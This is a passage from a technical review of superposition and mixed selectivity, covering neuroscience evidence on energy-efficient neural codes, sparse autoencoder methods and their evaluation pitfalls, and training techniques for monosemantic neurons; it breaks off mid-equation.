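This is the trade-off between neurons and spikes that Levy and Baxter described, except that here the additional neurons are mixed. If spikes use a lot of energy and idle neurons use little, the mixed code could be more energy-efficient. The theorems that favour selective neurons don't rule this out, because they apply only when activity is a linear function of the sources.

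Johnston and colleagues tested whether brains mix features when no behaviour requires it by analysing recordings from a monkey parietal area that processed two unrelated features at once. They interpret the results as evidence that brains use mixed codes for reliability as well as for flexible classification.

Which code carries more information per spike depends on what a downstream neuron decodes. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* studied animals that had to compare a remembered cue with a visible one and turn left or right depending on the combination. Some neurons in the posterior cortex fired on only one of the four types of trial. Without noise, a neuron that fires for one value of one cue is active on half the trials and gives 2 bits per spike about that cue, but nothing about whether the cues match. A mixed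 neuron that fires on only one type of trial gives 1.25 bits per spike about whether the cues match and the same amount about each cue. In the paper's simulations, mixed neurons were also more informative about the combination and less informative about each cue.

### Mixing can make the parts harder to recover

In *Neural population coding of multiple stimuli* (2015), Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma studied a different task, recovering individual objects from neurons' responses to several objects at once. When objects appear together, a cortical neuron's response is often close to a weighted average of its responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma calculated that some common kinds of mixing reduce accuracy more than even large cuts in the neurons' gain, which is how strongly they respond to a stimulus.

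A linear example with two neurons shows how this can happen. Let

$$h_1=(1-w)s_1+w s_2,\qquad h_2=w s_1+(1-w)s_2,$$

and add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each. The sum of the two neurons gives $s_1+s_2$, but their difference gives only $(1-2w)(s_1-s_2)$, so the reader has to amplify it along with its noise. The error variance for each stimulus is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{(1-2w)^2}\right).$$

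The error variance is $\sigma^2$ with no mixing, $2.5\sigma^2$ at $w=0.25$ and $13\sigma^2$ at $w=0.4$. If noise variance is proportional to the response, halving the gain would double the error variance, so mixing is worse than halving the gain once $w$ exceeds about 0.21. If noise variance is constant, halving the gain would quadruple the error variance, and mixing is worse only once $w$ exceeds about 0.31.

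Some mixing does no harm. Rotating the stimulus directions by 45 degrees, as with French and dogs, mixes both neurons completely but leaves the error variance at $\sigma^2$. The loss above comes from directions that overlap. Orhan and Ma derived conditions under which mixing is harmless, and found that the loss is smaller when neurons mix the stimuli in different proportions.

Rigotti's result and Orhan and Ma's can both hold because they concern different tasks. Classifying combinations requires the responses to different conditions to spread over many dimensions, while recovering the components requires each component to keep a distinct direction. The three-neuron code for two yes-or-no variables meets both requirements because it has two selective neurons and one for the combination.

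### Mixed selectivity is not yet superposition

The prefrontal recordings had more neurons than conditions, and mixing increased the number of dimensions that the responses used. In superposition, features share dimensions because there are too few for each feature to have its own. An individual neuron may look the same in both cases, so evidence for superposition in a brain would have to show both overlap and recovery, the two conditions in the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt.

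Recording only part of a population can create overlap that the whole population doesn't have. Suppose an area has 1,000 neurons and 1,000 features, and the features' directions are perpendicular but spread over all the neurons. An experimenter who records only 100 neurons sees 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions, so many of them must overlap. If few features are active at once, a decoder might still recover them from this sample. The sample would then meet the definition of superposition, although the whole area does not.

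### Do rewards warp the grid?

Two experiments in the same 2019 issue of *Science* can help test when saving energy makes neurons mix variables. Charlotte Boccara and colleagues found that grid patterns warped towards places where the animals had found rewards, so firing depended on both position and reward. William Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the patterns, which Dorrell and colleagues interpret as remaining purely spatial.

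Whittington and colleagues pointed to a difference in the rewards. Boccara's team kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day, whereas Butler's team alternated between sessions with randomly scattered rewards and sessions with a specific rewarded location. Whittington and colleagues at first explained the results by whether reward and position were independent. Dorrell and colleagues object that reward and position were dependent in both experiments, because Butler's animals were also more likely to find rewards in some places than in others.

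The range condition fits better. In Butler's experiment every combination of reward and position could occur, which favours separate neurons. In Boccara's, some combinations never occurred, so mixing could save energy. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was in one of two fixed places. The neurons stayed separate as the share of rooms with fixed reward places grew, and became mixed only when every room had them.

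The theory came after both experiments, which also differed in other ways. The contrast between them may also be less clean than the theory needs, since Butler and colleagues called their paper *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*. A stronger test would use one group of animals and add sessions with randomly placed rewards to a task that warps the grid. The range explanation predicts that the warping would disappear even if most sessions still used the fixed locations, as long as the random ones were common enough for the brain to represent them accurately.

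### Does rotating cortical activity require more spikes?

Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan tested the neuron axes more directly in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (2022). In their theory, how quickly a downstream neuron can learn from examples depends only on the dot products between responses, which rotation doesn't change. They rotated recorded activity from the visual cortex of mice and added baselines to keep the firing rates nonnegative. The real activity used fewer spikes in total than the rotated versions.

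For example, suppose two neurons are both silent for a third of stimuli, only the first fires for another third, and only the second fires for the rest. If each has an activity of 1 when it fires, their total activity averages 0.67. Rotating the responses by 45 degrees and adding the smallest baseline that keeps them from going negative raises that average by 77%, to 1.18.

The result supports the claim that saving energy favours the neuron axes over other rotations. But random rotations are a weak comparison, because almost any sparse, nonnegative activity needs large baselines after one. The result also doesn't depend on what each neuron represents. In the two-neuron example, the total rises by 77% whether the first neuron fires for dogs alone or for both dogs and French text, as long as the pattern of firing is the same. The test also doesn't cover mixed codes with different dot products,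 such as the exchanged code for cats and dogs, which used exactly as much energy as the selective one.

### What does a hungry visual cortex give up?

Unlike these studies, *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) changed the energy supply, by restricting the food of mice, and recorded from their primary visual cortex. The neurons' orientation tuning became 32% broader, and the mice became worse at fine visual discrimination. The broader tuning is the opposite of what we might expect if energy pressure sharpens selectivity.

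Food restriction weakened the currents through the neurons' AMPA receptors, which carry excitatory signals between neurons, and so reduced the ATP used at synapses by 29%. The neurons still fired about as often as in well-fed mice, because their input resistance rose, so that a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage moved closer to the firing threshold. In the corrected energy budget for rodents, receptors on receiving cells use half of the energy for signalling. If that share applies here, the neurons saved roughly 15% of their signalling energy.

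The broader tuning came from noisier voltages. Suppose a neuron's average voltage is 1 unit below threshold for its preferred orientation and 3 units below for another, with random fluctuations that have a standard deviation of 1. Its voltage is about 118 times as likely to be above threshold for the preferred orientation as for the other. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5, and both averages fall by half a unit so that the response to the preferred orientation stays the same, the ratio drops to about 16 and the neuron is less selective.

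In the model in *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission*, weaker synapses can also be an efficient response to scarcity, because the network then uses less energy to reduce noise that its neurons share. That model encodes how strong a stimulus is, though, so it doesn't predict the change in orientation tuning. The effect of food restriction also differs between the sexes. The original mice were male, and in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, females on restricted food showed no significant change in ATP use or orientation selectivity.

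So using less energy doesn't always make neurons more sharply tuned. The theorems about energy and selectivity identify the code that uses the least energy at a fixed accuracy, usually perfect recovery. The hungry mice instead saved energy by giving up accuracy. Their firing rates barely changed, so the experiment hardly affected the activity that those theorems minimize. Broader tuning is also different from mixing, because responding to a wider range of orientations doesn't make a neuron respond to other features.

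The experiment doesn't show what a long-term energy shortage would do either. The mice adjusted existing synapses, whereas evolution and development can change the number of neurons and their connections. To test the theorems, an experimenter would have to make firing use more energy while the animal still needed the same accuracy, and then measure whether neurons came to depend on fewer variables.

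### Looking for superposition in brains

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that brains use superposition too. Their main reason is that the world probably contains more possible features than a brain area has neurons, but this supports superposition only if the area needs to keep most of those features. They also cite their earlier finding that some linear combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than individual neurons, both in recordings from visual cortex and in artificial networks. That finding fits superposition, but it would also fit a rotated code with no overlap.

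If brains and networks use superposition, comparing them becomes harder. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, showed that a neuron representing one feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt n$ with a neuron that mixes that feature equally with $n-1$ others, or 0.58 for $n=3$. They trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features from different starting weights. The networks arranged the shared features differently, and almost no neuron in one had a mix of features that correlated above 0.5 with that of any neuron in the other. When sparse autoencoder latents were compared instead of neurons, networks with 16 or 32 neurons matched much better, but those with 8 matched worse, perhaps because the two networks in each pair had kept different features.

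Longon and colleagues then used image networks to predict human brain activity recorded in a large set of fMRI scans. Predictions improved when they used the networks' latents instead of their neurons. This doesn't show that the brain uses superposition, because they separated only the artificial networks' features. Each point in an fMRI scan also averages over many thousands of neurons, so it would mix features even if every neuron responded to only one.

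Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how far superposition can distort such comparisons. They considered two systems that encode the same $d$ features in $m$ neurons each, along independent random directions. For normally distributed weights, two standard measures of similarity, which compare how each system's responses to different stimuli relate to one another, both come out at about

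$$\frac{m}{m+d+1}.$$

With 1,000 features and 100 neurons each, two systems with identical features score only 0.09. If they have 500 neurons each and share only half their features, the same calculation gives 0.17, so the pair with less in common looks more alike. Simulations confirmed that such reversals happen. But a low score alone doesn't show superposition. Two systems with as many neurons as features would score only 0.5, because random directions overlap even when there are enough neurons to avoid it.

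Liu, Issa and colleagues also compared pairs of trained image networks. In most cases, one network's latents predicted the second network's activity better than the first network's neurons did. The latents had been trained partly to reconstruct the second network's activity, which could account for some of the improvement. They haven't tested brain recordings. They also note that some brain responses, such as orientation tuning in V1 and selectivity for faces, vary little between individuals and even species, which suggests that brains may have neurons dedicated to some important features.

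## What can sparse autoencoders tell us about the code?

Researchers who compare networks by their sparse autoencoder latents assume that the latents correspond to features the networks use. Many claims that a training method has made a model less polysemantic depend on the same assumption. But a sparse autoencoder also learns a sparse code, and its training objective affects what its latents mean.

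### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ from the model into latents $z$, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(U(h-c)+b\bigr),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c .$$

Each column $D_i$ of the matrix $D$ is the direction of one latent and usually has length 1. There are typically many more latents than dimensions in $h$. Training minimises the average of

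$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

Since latents can't be negative, the second term penalizes their absolute activity. The full objective is nearly the one that Olshausen and Field used for images, with a model's activations in place of pixels. They wanted a code for images that might resemble the one in the visual cortex, but an SAE is supposed to reveal a code that the model already has, and its dictionary can be efficient without matching that code.

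The two methods also find their coefficients differently. Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each input, in which overlapping patterns compete, but an SAE computes all its latents in one pass. Suppose French text has the direction $(1,0)$, dogs have $(0,1)$, and a dictionary has a latent for each and a third, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, for French text about dogs. If the penalty is small, sparse coding would use only the third latent for the input $(1,1)$ and for weaker versions such as $(0.5,0.5)$. No encoder of the form above can do this at every strength. If the third latent must be zero for French alone and for dogs alone, however strong they are, then with $c=0$ its weights and bias cannot be positive, so it is also zero when both are present.

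Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery for this kind of reason, and evidence that a more complex encoder recovers features better. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the simple encoder anyway, because it can be trained on very large datasets and because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is much like a layer of the model, so its abilities should be similar.

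### From 512 neurons to millions of latents

That study, from the AI company Anthropic, analysed a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers had given up on training models with interpretable neurons, so they instead recorded the neurons' activations at 8 billion points in the text and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Some latents stopped firing during training, so they periodically reset these to represent inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They studied one set of 4,096 latents in detail and argued that the typical latent was interpretable. Several latents had specific effects on the model's output but didn't correspond to any single neuron.

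Other researchers soon trained SAEs on far larger models. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. Researchers also changed how SAEs limit the number of active latents. The penalty on $z_i$ makes latents too small, because shrinking a latent lowers the penalty even if it still fires on the same inputs. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ largest latents on each input and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

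Results on practical tasks have been less encouraging. In 2025, one group found that logistic regression on a model's activations generally detected concepts better than classifiers built on SAE latents, even when data were scarce or noisy. Another found that SAEs were not competitive with simpler methods for steering a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results in March 2025 and gave SAE research lower priority, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

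By 2026 some researchers were decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations. In a model with about 67 million parameters, one such method found 6,500 to 7,000 active components, whether the maximum number of components was set to half or four times the usual value. In the same comparison, larger sparse dictionaries had more active latents. The number of latents in an SAE is therefore a poor estimate of how many features a model has.

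### What compressed sensing guarantees

Klindt and colleagues use compressed sensing to argue that features can be recovered. The same theory underlies the earlier result that sparse optimisation needs a width of only about $k\log(d/k)$ when $k$ of $d$ features are active. If we ignore the constant factor, a width of 4,096 allows roughly 545 of a million features to be active at once.

This guarantee assumes that we know the feature directions, but interpretability researchers have to estimate them together with the feature values. Under further conditions, the sparse solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the features, but finding it is computationally hard, and SAE training isn't guaranteed to find it.

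The argument also depends on the features combining linearly in the activations. Klindt and colleagues support this with a theorem about networks trained to classify, but they acknowledge that it assumes as many dimensions as underlying variables, which excludes the usual case of superposition.

### Good reconstruction can hide the wrong features

An SAE that reconstructs activations well may still have the wrong dictionary. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed this with data from two clusters in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower SAE loss than the best dictionary of two latents, even though it split the clusters into hundreds of meaningless pieces.

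Korznikov and colleagues ran a larger test with known features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three features had a latent pointing in a similar direction (cosine above 0.8). A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

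For these numbers, $k\log(d/k)$ is 101, almost exactly the width of the activations, so the test was hard. But the TopK SAE succeeded, which shows that the directions could be recovered from the data. The BatchTopK SAE failed because of its design or training.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Explained variance therefore didn't reflect the large difference in how many features the designs recovered. TopK's advantage also didn't clearly carry over to a real language model, where it did little better than versions of itself with some parts fixed at random values.

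### The most compact dictionary can mix features

*Which* wrong dictionary an SAE prefers depends partly on what its loss makes expensive. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* studies this with data of the form

$$x=\sum_{\ell} c_\ell\,v_\ell ,$$

where $c_\ell$ is 1 if feature $\ell$ is present and 0 otherwise. For its main results the directions $v_\ell$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the data contain no superposition and any mixing comes from the SAE.

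The paper describes an SAE by three numbers. The rate $R$ is the average number of active latents, and the distortion $D$ is the mean squared reconstruction error. The polysemanticity of a dictionary with $M$ latents is

$$P=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Bigl(1-\max_\ell\cos^2(D_i,v_\ell)\Bigr).$$

A latent that points along one feature adds nothing to the sum, and an equal mixture of $n$ features adds $1-1/n$.

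The paper's most general theorem is that limiting $P$ can never lower the rate needed for a given distortion. This would be true of any additional limit, so the theorem doesn't show that monosemantic latents require a higher rate, and we need a particular case for that.

Suppose French text and dogs each appear in 5% of inputs, and appear together in 2%. With one latent for each, the average number of active latents is 0.10 and the reconstruction is exact. Suppose we then add a third latent for French text about dogs, and silence the other two whenever it fires. French appears alone in 3% of inputs, dogs alone in 3%, and both together in 2%, so the average falls to 0.08. The reconstruction is still exact, but $P$ rises from 0 to 0.17.

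The saving equals the probability that the features occur together. If they were independent, they would occur together on 0.25% of inputs, and the third latent would still save 0.0025.

No dictionary with one feature per latent can match this. If its latents fire only when their features are present, each feature that is present adds one either to the rate, if a latent represents it, or to the distortion, if none does. Therefore

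$$R+D=\mathbb{E}\sum_\ell c_\ell ,$$

which is 0.10 in the example. The mixed dictionary gets below this total because one active latent can stand for two features.

An SAE is penalized for active latents but not for having more of them, so it has an activity cost but no fixed cost, in the terms used earlier for neurons. Levy and Baxter's calculation favored larger populations when firing used a lot of energy, and the SAE's penalty similarly favors more latents, including latents for combinations of features. A dictionary could even have one latent for every combination and use only one at a time. Its rate of activity would be very low, but we would learn little from it about how the model combines features. A fixed cost per latent would discourage this, because adding a latent would be worthwhile only if its combination occurred often enough.

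When there are too few latents, mixing needs stronger conditions. Suppose there are three features but only two latents, and the best monosemantic dictionary represents features $j$ and $k$ and drops $i$. Replacing the latent for $j$ with one that fires when $i$ and $j$ occur together lowers the error if

$$p_{ij}+p_{ijk}>p_j+p_{jk},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly the features in its subscript are present. The left side is the probability that $i$ and $j$ are both present, and the right side is the probability that $j$ is present without $i$. So the joint latent is better when $i$ accompanies $j$ more than half the time. Correlation isn't strictly necessary, but if $i$ is rare, it can only accompany $j$ this often if the two are strongly correlated.

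It is also debatable whether a latent for "French text about dogs" is polysemantic. It fires only when both features are present, unlike a neuron that fires for either of two unrelated things. It is a mixture under $P$ because of its direction. The result is good evidence that compact dictionaries contain latents for combinations of features, but weaker evidence that they contain latents with several unrelated meanings.

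### Absorption

A similar saving can stop a latent from firing on some inputs that contain its feature. For example, "short" begins with S, so a general latent for S-words and a specific latent for "short" would both have to fire on it. The SAE can reduce activity by adding the S-word direction to the specific latent and leaving the general one inactive. David Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

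Shi and colleagues set out the calculation. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the perpendicular directions of the general and the specific feature. The general feature occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the specific one with probability $p_{11}$. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, consider an SAE with two latents, no biases and

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\langle w_1-\delta w_2,\,h\rangle\bigr),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\langle w_2,h\rangle\bigr),\quad D_1=w_1,\quad D_2=w_2+\delta w_1 .$$

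When both features are present, $z_1=1-\delta$ and $z_2=1$, so the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)w_1+(w_2+\delta w_1)=w_1+w_2 .$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the average activity, $p_{10}+(2-\delta)p_{11}$, falls as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta=1$, the general latent is inactive whenever the specific feature is present.

This version lets $D_2$ grow longer than 1, which artificially lowers the penalty. If we rescale $D_2$ to length 1 and enlarge $z_2$ to compensate, total activity on the joint input still falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so fixing the lengths weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

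Chanin and colleagues found a clear example in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most words beginning with S but did not fire on "short", where a second latent fired instead. Removing the second latent's contribution greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. That reduction disappeared once they took out just the part of the second latent that represented the first letter. Someone using the first latent to detect S-words would miss "short", and the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

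Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, so general latents in that part can't rely on specific latents elsewhere. In one comparison at equal sparsity, a measure of first-letter absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the SAE explained two percentage points less of the variance. As in the calculation, the code with monosemantic latents was less efficient.

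### Measuring a change in superposition

Suppose we change how a model is trained and want to know whether its features now overlap less. If we knew the features, we could compare their directions before and after. Otherwise, we have to use indirect measurements, each of which can change even if the overlap stays the same.

| Measurement | Change that suggests less superposition | Another possible cause |
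|---|---|---|
| SAE error at a fixed number of active latents | Falls | The model dropped features |
| Effective number of features | Falls | A few features became much more active than the rest |
| Overlap between latent directions | Falls | The SAE split fewer features into similar latents |
| How well a description predicts a neuron's activity | Rises | The features rotated towards the neuron axes |
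| How well one neuron detects a concept | Rises | The same rotation |

Descriptions can also be convincing without meaning much. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) compared individual neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT with random directions, collecting the sentences that most strongly activated each. According to Shi and colleagues, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. One neuron received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. Sentences that are close together in activation space tend to resemble each other, so the top inputs for almost any direction will have something in common.

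Korznikov and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who used SAEs to find interpretable latents in transformers with random weights. An untrained transformer still gives each word its own vector, so a latent that responds to one word can have a sensible description even though the model has learned nothing. An untrained model is therefore a useful control. In transformers trained to predict chess moves, the best SAE latents reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on an untrained model of the same design. On one common language-model metric, however, the untrained model scored higher than the trained one.

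Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs to learn much. They trained three restricted versions on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. In the first, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They froze the decoder directions in the second and the encoder weights in the third. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

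| SAE | Explained variance | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions also worked about as well for the second SAE as for the first (0.88 against 0.90). These scores are too close to prove that an SAE has found the model's features.

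However, Korznikov and colleagues go too far in treating the second SAE as almost random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The decoder can therefore still learn a lot under the constraint, and the encoder was unconstrained. The SAE with a fully random decoder is a stricter control, and it did much worse at reconstruction and editing. Across the models and layers they tested, full training significantly improved detection in 21 of 30 comparisons and editing in 20.

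*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* proposes another check on the metrics. If one SAE has both a higher rate and a higher distortion than another, a valid metric should give it a lower polysemanticity score, because looser limits on rate and distortion leave more room for monosemantic latents. A metric based on automated descriptions ranked 89% of such pairs of TopK SAEs in the opposite order. But the paper's theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity possible within given limits. These SAEs were not trained to minimise polysemanticity, so the one with higher rate and distortion could also be more polysemantic, and the metric could be right.

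Random variation between evaluations can also hide small improvements. In Chanin's audit of common benchmarks, repeating an evaluation on the same SAE typically changed some scores by 0.2% and others by 23%. A difference between two scores, each from a single evaluation, had to be at least about four times the metric's standard deviation to be reliable. On one metric, a perfect readout of a quarter of the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

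Model organisms with known features, such as the chess transformers, allow a more direct test. We could train one with and without the training change, check that both versions represent the same board properties equally well, and then compare how much the directions of those properties overlap. For an ordinary language model, random directions are a useful control. If the neurons score better after the change but random directions in the same layer do not, the features have probably moved towards the neuron axes without overlapping any less.

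## Can penalties on activity make neurons monosemantic during training?

An SAE penalizes activity only after a model has learned its code. A similar penalty on the model's own neurons during training might change the code itself, making the neurons as selective as good SAE latents. Most attempts in transformers target the MLP layers, which compute many neurons from the residual stream, apply a nonlinearity and add the result back to the stream. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, so a penalty on activity can affect what individual neurons represent.

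### Making it expensive to spread a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity instead of the loss. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

A neuron therefore keeps most of its activation only if its input is well above the other neurons' inputs. The vectors $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(2,2,2,2)$ have the same length, but SoLU turns them into about $(3.8,0,0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$. A feature on one neuron's axis loses about 5% of its strength in this example, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses 75%.

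Models with SoLU alone seemed much easier to interpret, but performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size. The models then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the researchers measured interpretability by reading the text that most strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU with LayerNorm raised the interpretable share from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. They rated 60 neurons from each model, so that increase is a difference of five neurons,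 which could be due to chance. LayerNorm without SoLU gave about half the improvement in the one model where they tried it.

LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. When SoLU shrinks a vector because its activity is spread out, LayerNorm enlarges it again. The softmax denominator, through which neurons suppress one another, cancels completely:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x))=\mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x}) .$$

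Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models were storing other features in small activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were unrelated to these words much more often after the LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to see and others harder to see. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure because a neuron's strongest activations can share one meaning while its weaker ones have many. The 60% is therefore the share of neurons with one dominant meaning, and some of these neurons may also have other meanings.

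### Equal loss, different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* tested whether making neurons monosemantic has to reduce performance. Its networks used 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover 512 features from a random compression into 64 dimensions, with about eight features present at a time. Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different degrees of monosemanticity. At the highest rate in one series, 503 of the features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons fired for a large fraction of the features.

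The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.125, so a neuron that responds to one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present. A negative bias keeps it from firing unless its own feature is there. When the researchers started all biases near $-1$, training produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried. No neuron fired at first, so the network couldn't learn, and they had to let the biases decay slowly towards zero until some neurons became active. This method worked about as well as the best penalty on absolute activity.

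Even these networks kept some highly polysemantic neurons: 33 when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64 and 130 when it had 128. These neurons have positive biases and respond to most features. Together they pass on a rough linear copy of the input, which the network uses to adjust its confidence in each feature.

The negative biases that made neurons monosemantic slightly lowered the loss when there were more than 512 neurons, but slightly raised it when there were 256 to 512. Monosemanticity also depended on feature sparsity. When the average number of features present reached about twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

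### Noise makes firing costly

Random noise can produce similar negative biases without any penalty on activity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 10,000 ReLU neurons to rebuild clean images from noisy ones. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons fired for each image.

The reason is the ReLU. Suppose the noise added to a neuron's input has a standard deviation of 1. The input's value without noise determines how much of the noise passes through the ReLU.

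| Input without noise | Mean squared change in activation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.08 |
| −2 | 0.006 |

A neuron passes nearly all its noise on to the reconstruction when it fires, but blocks nearly all of it when it is well below threshold. The network therefore does best if each neuron stays silent unless firing improves the reconstruction. Neurons with similar weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up. This encourages neurons to specialise in different parts of the data.

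A penalty on absolute activity keeps growing as a neuron fires more strongly, but the noise that gets through levels off once the neuron is well above threshold. Noise therefore acts more like a fixed penalty on each active neuron. It also favors strong responses, because they stand out better, whereas dropout favors redundancy.

In *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014) had already found that injected noise makes activity sparser and less correlated. Bricken and colleagues corrected some of their equations and worked out the mechanism. An older approximation treats small noise as a penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input, but training with that penalty alone didn't produce sparse activity. The approximation assumes very small noise, so it doesn't capture the benefit of keeping neurons away from the threshold.

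They also trained small language models with three MLP layers, adding noise before each one and removing it after 200,000 steps. At one noise level, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first layer, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third. Activity stayed sparse after the noise was removed, and performance was significantly worse only at the highest noise level. But an image classifier's accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%.

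In the image autoencoders, many neurons came to detect edges or spots, as neurons in the visual system do. The researchers suggested that noise might also reduce polysemanticity. In the language models, noise made activity sparse with little loss of performance, but the researchers did not test what the neurons responded to.

### One active neuron can still have two meanings

Researchers at Anthropic took activation sparsity to its limit by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removes superposition, because a feature can't be spread across several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data has four equally common features that never occur together, and each feature determines the next token.

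If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts the token correctly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens. Its cross-entropy loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron has two meanings and fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

The choice of loss matters here, as it did for the network that computed 100 functions. Guessing among $k$ equally likely tokens gives an expected squared error of $1-1/k$, so the two codes in the example have the same error, $\tfrac34\times\tfrac23=\tfrac12$ for the first and $\tfrac12$ for the second. More generally, if $n$ such features fall into $G$ groups that the model can tell apart, the squared error is $1-G/n$ whatever the group sizes. Cross-entropy, however, is lowest when the groups are equal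 in size, so it favours giving every neuron a similar number of meanings.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make language models fully monosemantic. Their example supports a narrower conclusion, because it has only one neuron for four features. With four neurons, the best code would give each feature its own neuron and reduce the loss to zero. Activation sparsity is therefore not enough when neurons are scarce, but it might work in a much wider layer. Language may have so many rare features that neurons are always scarce. If so, widening the layer would reduce the number of meanings per neuron, but not to one.

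### A wide layer with eight active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined sparse activity with wide layers. They trained five-layer language models with a 256-dimensional residual stream on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\bigr),$$

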